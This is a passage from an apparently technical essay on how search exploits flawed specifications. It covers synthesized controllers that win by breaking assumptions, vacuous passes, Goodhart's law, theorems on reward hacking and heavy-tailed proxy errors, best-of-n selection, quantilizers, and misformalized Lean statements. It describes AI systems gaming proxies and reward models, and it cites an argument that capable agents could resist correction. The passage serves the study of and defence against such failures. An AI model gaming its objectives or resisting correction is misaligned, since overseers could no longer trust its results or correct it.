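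The symbols keep their intended meanings here. The specification is true of many possible runs, as a useful specification should be, and the controller can determine which kind of run takes place. Without that ability, it could not exploit the specification this way. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes controllers that cannot influence their environment at all. Such a controller may violate its guarantees once the environment has broken an assumption, but it cannot cause the environment to break one.

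Breaking an assumption is sometimes acceptable, for example if the environment is an enemy. But the "environment" is often the rest of the same system, which other engineers are building, and a component that satisfies its specification by making the other parts fail is useless.

### Repairs to synthesis

Bloem and colleagues want a controller not only to satisfy the conditional but also to meet its guarantees as well as it can after an assumption fails, keep trying when it cannot be certain of success, and help the environment meet the assumptions. In their example, a flight control system has to work correctly only if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the controller can stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy the conditional.

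Different approaches to synthesis amount to different rankings of the four possible outcomes. Only the order within a column matters.

| Outcome | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| assumptions and guarantees both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| only the guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| only the assumptions hold | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| neither holds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The controller that never grants anything ends up in the bottom row. The standard ranking treats that outcome as equal to complete success. The error-resilient ranking gives the controller a reason to issue grants, but still ranks breaking everything above breaking only the guarantees. The cooperative ranking makes breaking everything the worst outcome.

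The rules of GR(1), a popular fragment of temporal logic, partly repair this problem. They treat safety properties, which are violated at a definite step, differently from liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. The controller must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the useless controller in the example, because it misses a grant before the environment has done anything wrong. But if we weaken the guarantee so that a grant has to come eventually instead of at the next step, there is no particular step at which the controller has failed, and it can again win by never granting anything.

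Engineers can also test a specification in advance by swapping the players' roles to see whether the environment could meet its assumptions whatever the controller did. The request example fails this test. Bloem and colleagues consider the test rather strict, since a specification can fail it without being bad. They reviewed 11 approaches, and none met all of their goals.

In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) found that existing tools regularly produce controllers of this kind. In their example, two robots share a maze of three columns and two rows, and can pass between the rows only through the middle column. The controlled robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The assumption is that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners. Since they can't occupy the same cell, the sensible strategy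 is to take turns using the middle column.

The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy. If the other robot does not set off at once, the controlled robot enters the middle passage and stays there forever. If the other robot crosses to the upper row, the controlled robot moves to its lower left goal and stays there. Either way, the other robot can no longer complete its rounds, so the assumption is false and the controlled robot wins without doing its own job.

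Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that they call non-conflictingness. After any finite stretch of play, the other robot must still have some way to meet its assumptions. We can't add this to the specification as another clause, because a temporal formula of this kind is true or false of a single run, whereas non-conflictingness depends on the other ways the run could have continued. They instead changed the synthesis algorithm to consider only strategies with this property.

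In the maze experiments, the standard algorithm blocked the other robot whenever it could. In the smallest maze, its blocking strategy had 10 internal states, compared with 46 for the new algorithm's strategy. In a maze 63 columns wide, the numbers were 397 and 14,259, and the computing time rose from less than a second to 32 seconds. Part of the difference in size arises because blocking is simple. When the researchers made blocking impossible by allowing the other robot to jump over the controlled one, the standard algorithm's strategy needed 4,938 states in the wide maze.

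Their requirement is also formal and has its own gap. It ensures that the other robot has some way to continue, but that robot may be unable to take it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a robot that must return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go on to the upper right. Their improved controller would still block it. In later research on cooperative controllers, *Admissibility Over Winning* (2024) proposes robot strategies that guarantee task completion where possible while seeking cooperation, and otherwise make the best attempt they can.

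Another approach is to leave the algorithm unchanged and show the specification writer where the controller can win by breaking an assumption. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a tool that adds an impossible guarantee to the specification and solves the game again. No controller can meet the new guarantee, so it can still win only from positions where it can break an assumption. The specification writer can then decide whether this behavior is a mistake.

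### Vacuous passes

Vacuity detection also tests whether part of a formula matters by making that part impossible to satisfy. It was developed for model checking, in which a program examines all the reachable states of a finished design to determine whether a formula holds. Suppose the formula for the workshop is "whenever a person is in the rectangle, the saw is off", and the design passes. To test for vacuity, we replace "the saw is off" with something always false. The formula now amounts to "no person is ever in the rectangle". If the design still passes, the part about the saw played no role in the original result.

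Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh at IBM introduced an efficient method for detecting vacuous passes in 1997. They reported that typically 20 per cent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment. In 1999, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to a much larger class of temporal formulas. They replace part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and check the design again. If the design now fails, the failing run shows a case where that part matters, such as one in which Ana enters the rectangle and the saw stops.

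Later experience was more mixed. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that, according to other studies, users do not consider every vacuous pass a problem. In the workshop, for example, if the owner has put a locked gate in front of the saw, the formula passes vacuously because nobody ever enters the rectangle, which is what the gate is for. The test can't distinguish this from a vacuous pass that happens for a much worse reason, such as a broken tag reader that never registers anyone.

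A specification can also be vacuous before there is any design to check. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a specification inherently vacuous if changing one of its parts can produce a simpler, equivalent specification, and shows that this is true exactly when every system that satisfies the specification does so vacuously.

The useless request controller also passes vacuously, but it was produced by a search. In model checking, engineers make a design for their own reasons, and it happens to pass vacuously. Synthesis software searches for any design that passes, so it can produce a vacuous one even if no engineer would have thought of it. This is the clearest support so far for the idea that search makes a logical loophole more dangerous, although the loophole here is a false assumption and has nothing to do with what the words refer to.

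According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checking has become standard in commercial model checkers, but the checks that most AI agents have to pass, such as running a command or a test suite, have no equivalent. Versions exist for AI-written proofs. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) replace the conclusion of a theorem with a meaningless symbol and see whether the proof still works. If it does, the hypotheses probably contradict each other, and contradictory hypotheses prove anything. They developed the check after finding contradictory hypotheses in a statement that an AI judge had accepted as a faithful translation.

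*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines AI-written programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. An "ensures" clause states what must be true of a program's result. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for generating verified programs, and ran it ten times on each of 164 simple coding problems. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but only 1.9 per cent of the accepted ones had an ensures clause that referred to anything defined in the specification.

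The 1.9 per cent figure is not the share of meaningful proofs, because a clause can express a sensible condition directly, without referring to a definition elsewhere, as Vempaty and colleagues point out. A more informative figure is that 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no ensures clause, so the verifier had checked properties such as termination but not whether the programs' answers were right. This wasn't specification gaming either, because the AI system was following an example in the method's prompt that had no ensures clause.

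A specification can also be too weak without being vacuous. In one of Vempaty and colleagues' examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes. The specification would also pass a vacuity check, because it excludes some results, such as −1. In the researchers' own system, every verified program had a clause that referred to the specification, but 11 per cent of these programs on one set of problems and 15 per cent on another still failed hidden tests.

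Weakness may be much more common than vacuity in AI-written specifications. *Re:Form* (2025) reports on 115 failures by a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to write Dafny specifications. Sixty of the specifications were too weak, only four were trivial, and the verifier could not prove the other 51. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task in which paired numbers had to have no common factor. An AI system required only that they not both be even, which accepts the pair 3 and 6.

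### Looking for unintended models first

Finding weaknesses in a specification requires searching for outcomes that satisfy it but that its author would reject. An optimizer may come across such outcomes, so it makes sense for the author to look for them first. Daniel Jackson's *Alloy* (2019) describes a language and tool for this search. The user describes a design in first-order logic with some extra operators, and the tool looks for structures that fit the description. If the user also states a property that the design should have, the tool looks for a structure that fits the description but lacks the property. In our notation, that is a model of D and φ in which ψ fails.

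No program can carry out such a search for structures of every size, so the user sets a limit, for example five objects of each type. Jackson argues that this is justified because most mistakes show up in small examples. Even so, a design with five relations among five objects has about 10³⁷ possible states. Alloy translates the problem into true-or-false variables and passes it to a solver, which can usually find an answer after examining a tiny part of that space. To save time, Alloy also adds constraints that keep the solver from considering equivalent cases. These are permuted copies of a structure, the kind of unintended model in Putnam's theorem.

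Jackson's main example is a defence against an attack on websites, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. In the proposed defence, the browser labels each request with the server it originated from, and a server rejects requests that carry another server's label. Alloy checked whether a bad server could ever cause a request that a good server accepts, and found a counterexample in 30 milliseconds on a 2012 laptop. A page from the good server contains a request to the bad server, which replies by redirecting the browser back to the good server. The redirected request still has the good server's label, so the good server accepts it, and the attack succeeds without breaking any rule of the design.

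Jackson's first counterexample contained a request embedded in the response to that same request, which is impossible. This unintended model was outside W and appeared because Jackson had left an obvious fact out of the description. Adding the fact removed it. A person has to look at each counterexample and decide whether the design is wrong or the description is incomplete.

Pamela Zave used Alloy to show that Chord, a well-known network protocol whose inventors had emphasised its simplicity, was incorrect, and then developed a corrected version. A team at the University of Washington used Alloy to find several safety-critical flaws in the control software of a radiotherapy machine, and fixed them before the software went into use.

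All these searches need a formal statement of ψ, or at least of a property close to it, and we lack one for concepts like harm and honesty. Alloy can also generate examples that fit a description without a property to check, and Jackson came to think he had underestimated how useful this is. The examples often reveal misunderstandings about which properties matter. The owner of the workshop could ask for a few arrangements in which the rule holds, see one with the saw next to Ben, and realise that the rule should have been about the saw. It is usually easier to recognise a bad outcome than to define one in advance. But Alloy's analyses typically cover only short sequences of events, so if the robot needed forty moves to bring the saw to Ben, the owner might never see that example.

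## How search changes the odds of an unintended solution

A counterexample from a tool like Alloy proves that a specification has at least one unintended solution. That refutes a claim of safety, but it doesn't show whether the workshop robot will choose that solution. The odds depend on how common unintended solutions are among the candidates the optimizer considers, how easily its search can find them, and whether they score higher than the good candidates. We can't learn any of this from Putnam's arguments.

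### The best of n plans

Suppose the robot's software draws up plans for the day at random and throws away those that would break the owner's rule. Of the plans that pass, 99 per cent are good. The other 1 per cent are unintended plans, in which the robot drags the saw out of the yellow rectangle and works beside Ben. The software scores each plan by the number of planks it yields and carries out the best of *n* plans. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for good plans and between 0 and 1.1 for unintended ones. Unintended plans can score higher because a robot that cuts outside the rectangle never has to stop when someone enters the rectangle.

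Only an unintended plan can score above 1. One plan in a hundred is unintended, and one in eleven of those scores above 1, so each draw has a 1 in 1,100 chance of producing such a plan. If any of the *n* plans scores above 1, the winner is unintended. If none does, the winner is unintended with probability 10/1,099, which is the share of unintended plans among those scoring 1 or less. Together, these give

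P(unintended) = 1 − (1,089/1,099) × (1,099/1,100)ⁿ

Now suppose that dragging the saw takes so long that no unintended plan scores above 0.9. An unintended plan can win only if all *n* plans score 0.9 or less, and the same reasoning gives

P(unintended) = 0.01 × 0.901ⁿ⁻¹

| Plans compared | Winner unintended, if such plans score up to 1.1 | Winner unintended, if such plans score up to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
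| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.00003% |
| 1,000 | 60% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | practically 0 |

The specification's unintended solutions are the same, and equally common, in both columns. More search makes the robot almost certain to choose one of them in the first column and almost certain to avoid them in the second.

Changing the proportion of unintended solutions has less effect, because a long enough search will almost always choose the kind of plan that can score highest, however rare it is. If half of all passing plans were unintended but none scored above 0.9, the best of 100 would be unintended only 0.3 per cent of the time. If only one passing plan in a million was unintended but such plans scored up to 1.1, the software would need about 7.6 million draws to have an even chance of choosing one. With ten times as many draws, the chance would be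 99.9 per cent.

A better search method than random drawing can also make rare solutions easy to find. Suppose the robot needs forty particular moves to bring the saw to Ben and has four options at each step. There are about 10²⁴ possible sequences, so random drawing would almost never find the right one. But if the score rises with every correct move, software that tries all four options at each step and keeps the best needs only 160 trials. If the score instead falls for the first thirty moves, the same software will reject the plan at its first move, however well the finished plan would score. The owner can therefore change the odds by installing a new planner, without changing the rule.

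### Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The title of Scott Garrabrant's essay *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), listed under *Goodhart's Law* on the forum LessWrong, describes the role of search.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can fail. In the regressional variant, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so the top scorers are partly lucky. In the extremal variant, the measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in the extreme conditions that produce the highest scores. The yellow rectangle fails this way once the robot starts moving the saw. In the causal variant, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not affect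 it, so repainting the rectangle in an empty corner protects nobody. In the adversarial variant, someone with other aims exploits the measure. For example, a contractor who earns a bonus for every week without a recorded violation might turn the cameras to the wall.

The regressional variant alone is fairly mild, since a plan that scores highest partly by luck may still be good. The 1.1 in the workshop example is an extremal failure, and the best-scoring plan there is bad.

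### Omitted attributes and hackable proxies

Several theorems give conditions under which optimizing a proxy for the real goal does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who cares about multiple attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of each attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs.

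Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts with amounts of 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and its objective counts only revenue and engagement quality. At first it corrects an imbalance, and the total rises to 20 when all four amounts are 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

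In the general theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large for every choice of omitted attributes and every optimization method that eventually maximizes the proxy. This requires two assumptions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If the saw is bolted to the floor, the robot cannot produce more planks by making Ben less safe, so leaving his safety out of the objective does no harm.

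Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. If the robot can keep every attribute the proxy omits constant, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, a person can keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot might waste resources, the strategy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

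Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if each room is either cleaned or not, with nothing in between. A higher proxy score then means the robot cleaned at least one more of the two counted rooms, which is worth at least as much as any loss from skipping the kitchen.

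That changes if the robot can act at random. Compare a policy of cleaning only the attic with one of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times out of ten. The first scores higher on the proxy, 1 to 0.9, but lower on the true reward, 1 to 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomized policies are available in an environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Restricting the robot to policies that score near the maximum on the proxy does not help. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

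Like Putnam's theorem, the first result establishes only that something exists, in this case a pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. An optimizer may never move from the better policy to the worse, so the result doesn't prove that optimizers will game every imperfect objective. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". A pair also counts if the proxy undervalues a very good policy, which the optimizer may be unlikely to find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand and found that optimization led to hacking in five of nine settings.

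A definition closer to the practical worry compares the result of optimization with what one had before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for a proxy has a lower true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward under the base policy, which is usually the case when someone chose the proxy for good reasons. By this definition, the recommendation system is hacking its objective by the end, but was not when the total was 20.

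The size of the error in a proxy does not reliably predict the size of the loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal worth a large reward M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can reach the goal again. The proxy is correct except at one intermediate state on the way to the goal, where it gives a reward of M/20. The agent stays in that state and never goes on to the goal, because collecting M/20 at every time step gives a higher average reward than reaching the goal occasionally.

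### Errors with heavy tails

In the workshop example, only the unintended plans could score above 1. Real scores often have no fixed maximum, so we have to compare how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *t* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *t*. The distribution of wealth is an example. A normal distribution, such as that of human height, is light-tailed.

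Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X an error. Suppose V and X are independent and an optimizer accepts only candidates for which U is at least *t*. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average true value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates as *t* increases. A very high score is then almost always due to a huge error, so it carries no information about quality. If X's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that one shouldn't optimize too hard in the heavy-tailed case but can go "full speed ahead" in the light-tailed one.

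Developers of language models train the system to score well on a reward model, a neural network that imitates human ratings. They usually try to contain such errors by subtracting points when the system departs from its original behaviour. This penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty cannot rule out disaster if the score is heavy-tailed. For any target score and any positive limit on the divergence, some policy stays within the limit and scores above the target on average.

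A policy can raise its average score substantially while diverging little from the original system if it occasionally produces answers with extremely high scores. Suppose the original system's answers score above *t* with probability 1/*t*². A new policy raises the probability of answers scoring above 10,000 to one in a thousand and changes almost nothing else. This adds at least 10 to the average score, while the divergence is only about 0.01. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so nearly all of the increase in score is error. The theorem proves that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to lead to other policies, with both score and divergence growing.

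They also tested whether the scores of actual reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and searched for strings with unusually high scores. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails, which should be good news, but Leo Gao and colleagues had found in 2023 that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true quality.

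Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption is to blame. In their example, true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer makes no errors about candidates whose value is below −1 or above 1, but its errors about the mediocre candidates in between are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. A search for extreme scores still finds mediocre candidates with large errors, because these are much more common than extraordinary candidates. As the score threshold rises, the average value of the candidates found approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better a mediocre candidate is, the smaller the error it needs to pass. With either limit, the optimizer eventually gains nothing from a higher threshold.

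### Best-of-n selection in language models

In best-of-*n* sampling, a common way to use language models, the model writes *n* answers and a reward model picks the best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this needs no further training but can make reward hacking worse if the reward model is flawed. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), performance commonly rises and then falls as *n* increases, and combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

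*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a condition for the turning point, the hacking threshold. Let *u* be an answer's percentile by score, from 0 to 1, and r(*u*) the average true value of answers at that percentile. The best of *n* answers has a percentile near *u* with density *n*uⁿ⁻¹, so its average true value is the integral of r(*u*) weighted by this density. Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero gives

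∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

In the workshop example where unintended plans score up to 1.1, suppose a good plan is worth its score and an unintended plan is worth nothing. The winner's average worth is 0.50 with one plan, peaks at 0.93 with 33 plans, and falls to 0.40 with 1,000. If an unintended plan is worth −10 because it may injure Ben, the owner should stop at nine plans. However, choosing the stopping point this way requires the true value, r(*u*), and an owner who could calculate that would not need a proxy.

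Researchers can measure how search changes the odds of an unintended solution when questions have checkable answers. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Success depends mainly on which group usually scores higher when there are few answers, and on which group has the heavier upper tail when there are many. As the number of answers grows, performance may therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

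If both groups have normally distributed scores, selection first helps and then hurts when the correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but the incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). The highest of *n* draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log *n*), so the incorrect answers catch up at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This number is very sensitive to the spreads. Suppose the means differ by 1 and the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the turning point is at about 270,000 answers, but at 1.25 it drops to about 3,000. A developer who tested the system with a hundred answers per question would see no sign of the problem in either case.

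Yano and colleagues then scored existing sets of 10,000 answers, one set for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores in all the settings they summarize, while incorrect answers often had the larger variance. This pattern produces a rise in accuracy followed by a fall, and accuracy did fall in some settings. In others it levelled off or kept rising, but more slowly than it would have if the selector always recognised a correct answer.

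They also propose a rule for stopping early. The software fits two normal distributions to the scores it has seen, assumes that the group with the higher mean is correct, and stops once it passes the estimated turning point. This saved computation and improved accuracy on the problems where reward hacking occurred. It did not improve accuracy on problems where more answers kept helping. Assuming that the higher-scoring group is correct is reasonable for arithmetic but hard to check for "harms nobody", where a uniformly high-scoring group of answers might be the unintended one.

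### Should there be a limit on optimization?

Maier, Maier and David (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025) argue from results like these that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. They start from the claim that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and the system's capacity are finite. They add that the objective itself imperfectly captures what the developer wants, because human preferences are vague and depend on context.

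Maier and colleagues then cite theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, which compare the tail of the goal with that of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimization stays useful. As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier, optimization becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the expected value falls without limit. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can determine in advance which case applies or when optimization will stop helping. Maier and colleagues conclude that the harmful case is a plausible default. They add that highly capable agents would tend to resist correction, so continued optimization could lead to an irreversible loss of control.

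Their point about the breaking point is strong. The turning points of 3,000 and 270,000 came from standard deviations that differed by 0.05, and nobody can estimate the spread of errors about harm that precisely. But a discrepancy does not make the harmful case likely. The objective in the workshop example is equally imperfect whether unintended plans score up to 1.1 or only up to 0.9, and in the second case limiting search would make the robot more dangerous. Maier and colleagues expect heavy tails because a discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves open. That is plausible for a goal as broad as satisfying human preferences, but it has not been proved, and the theorems they use cover particular families of distributions. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues found are some evidence against it, though weakened by the failure of independence.

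Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting the system's capacity, but developers can't tell where to stop if they don't know the breaking point. Developers can avoid this problem by limiting how far the optimizer may depart from behaviour that people already trust.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed such a limit, called a "quantilizer," while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a distribution γ over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer sorts the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to the original weights. It imitates γ when *q* = 1 and becomes an ordinary maximizer, restricted to actions that have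 some probability under γ, as *q* approaches 0.

The safety guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Within the top fraction, the quantilizer raises the probability of each action from γ(a) to γ(a)/q, and it lowers all other probabilities to zero. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of it counts.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Let c(a) be a hidden cost that is never negative. Then

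E_quantilizer[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = E_γ[c]/q

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*. If we set the cost to 1 for unintended solutions and 0 for everything else, the probability of an unintended solution is at most 1/*q* times its probability under γ. The proof makes no assumption about which actions are bad, how their scores are distributed or how heavy the tails are.

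Suppose the workshop robot uses a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, and γ is the distribution of passing plans from the first example, in which unintended plans score up to 1.1. The bound is 1 per cent divided by 0.1, or 10 per cent. The actual figure is lower because only 18.1 per cent of unintended plans score above about 0.901, the cutoff for the top tenth. These plans make up 0.181 per cent of all plans, and therefore about 1.8 per cent of the top tenth. The bound would be exact if every unintended plan were in the top tenth.

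Choosing the best of ten sampled plans has the same 10 per cent limit on the chance of an unintended plan, since the chance that the sample contains one is at most ten times 1 per cent. But the chosen plan has an average score of 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer. This illustrates another of Taylor's results, that no strategy has a higher expected score than a quantilizer under the same limit on how much likelier any action may become.

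An average of 0.95 is close to the best possible score for a good plan, so caution sacrifices little performance here. It sacrifices much more if good solutions are rare. To have a good chance of finding a plan that turns up only once in a million draws from γ, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a million, and the bound then allows an unintended solution to become a million times more likely than it is under γ. In the workshop, a *q* of 0.01 gives a bound of 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing, and the actual share of unintended plans is 9.9 per cent. At *q* = 0.001, the actual share is 91 per cent.

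The guarantee also depends on γ. If the trusted plans come from people who regularly leave the saw running, a quantilizer may leave it running up to 1/*q* times as often. The distribution can also change when the people behind it learn about the selection. In a discussion of *When to use quantilization*, one participant considers picking a teacher at random from those whose measured performance is above some threshold. This works best if there is a limit to how far teachers inflate their results, for example by drilling pupils for a test. But if all teachers exploit the measure as far as they can, the top of the distribution may consist of those who are best at drilling.

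The proof requires that hidden effects are never good. *When to use quantilization* argues that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of γ has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might discard the actions whose hidden benefits had been making up for the hidden costs of others. It also argues that if hidden losses have a fixed limit, quantilizing has no advantage over maximizing in the worst case. Quantilizing is most attractive for tasks that people can already do reasonably well, where a modest improvement is enough and anything missing from the objective can only make things worse.

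MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the robot quantilizes each of its forty moves separately with *q* = 0.1, a given sequence of moves can become up to 10⁴⁰ times as likely as under γ, so the bound is useless. Quantilizing the entire sequence at once reduces the factor to 10 but removes most of the benefit. For example, if a schedule consists of 1,000 independent tasks, each with a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, high and low scores average out. Nearly all schedules then average close to 0.5 per task, and the top tenth average only about 0.516.

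## What proof-search systems do with flawed formal statements

The workshop robot's odds came from invented numbers, but automated theorem proving offers real cases. It is the cleanest test available of what a powerful search does with a flawed specification, because the specification is an exact formal statement, a small program checks the proofs, and experts can usually say what the statement should have meant. A valid proof of the wrong statement is an unintended solution because it passes the formal check without answering the intended question.

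### Lean, its kernel and misformalization

Most of the evidence comes from Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. A theorem without a proof carries the placeholder "sorry", which a prover has to replace with a proof. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then checks every step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that this guarantee is narrow, because the kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement but can't compare that statement with the informal problem behind it.

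A misformalization is a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the informal original. Some of these mistakes are easy to make in Lean because its arithmetic gives every expression a value. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a statement that looks right but is false in one edge case.

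### Three senses of "density"

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, searches for Lean proofs with language-model agents that revise their attempts in response to error messages. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran it on 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. The agents could not change what they had to prove, because they could edit only marked parts of the file and a separate program compared the final theorem with the original.

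For two of the nine, #125 and #741(i), the system first settled a statement that used an unintended sense of "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is, roughly, the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. More exactly, if the share of the numbers from 1 to N that are in the set approaches a limit as N grows, that limit is the set's natural density. The even numbers, for example, have natural density 1/2.

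But the numbers with an even number of digits have no natural density. Their share is 10/11 up to 99, about 1/11 up to 999, 10/11 again up to 9,999, and so on. Their upper density is 10/11 and their lower density is 1/11, the highest and lowest values that the share keeps approaching. If a set has a natural density, its upper and lower densities are equal.

Problem #125 concerns two sets, the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set have positive density. AlphaProof Nexus first settled this for natural density. On that reading, the answer is "no" even if the share of numbers up to N that are such sums merely fails to converge as N grows, as happens for numbers with an even number of digits. The corrected question was about lower density, which the system proved is zero. The proof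 uses powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide to show that the share drops by at least 1 per cent at some larger scale, and repeats this step indefinitely. The new result is stronger, since a set with lower density zero can't have positive natural density.

In #741(i), correcting the type of density reversed the answer. The problem is whether every set A whose pairwise sums have positive density can be divided into two parts that each have the same property. The system proved that the answer is no for natural density. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the system proved that the answer is yes in that case. The proof assigns alternate blocks of A to the two parts. Each block is far longer than everything before it, so each part dominates at infinitely many scales, which is enough for a positive upper density.

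In both cases, one word gets a different reading while the others keep their meanings. This can change what a statement permits, whereas Putnam's permutation of a whole language cannot. But people rather than the search introduced the unintended reading, through the definition of density they put in the Lean file before the search began. The system could only prove or disprove the statement as written there, and doing so exposed the unintended reading.

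Something similar happened with problem 57 on a well-known list by Ben Green. The problem asks whether two classes of functions on abelian groups are the same. The system solved a version for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The system could not immediately solve the intended version, but numerical experiments suggested a counterexample on a group with three elements, and the system proved that it works.

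Problems that ask for a value as well as a proof can give a prover some influence over the question. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), which describes the public collection that supplied the Erdős statements, discusses a Lean statement of the form "1 / 2 × 2 = ?" in which the prover fills in the blank. Lean determines the equation's number type only after processing both sides. If the prover enters 1 as a rational number, then 1 / 2 is one half and the equation is true. If it enters 0 as a natural number, Lean rounds 1 / 2 down to 0 and the equation is also true.

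A prover could therefore choose the reading that makes its answer correct. This is the closest match in the Lean evidence to the suspicion that an optimizer will look for a convenient interpretation. The collection prevents it by requiring whoever writes a statement to declare the kind of number in advance.

### Test lemmas and the count of 44

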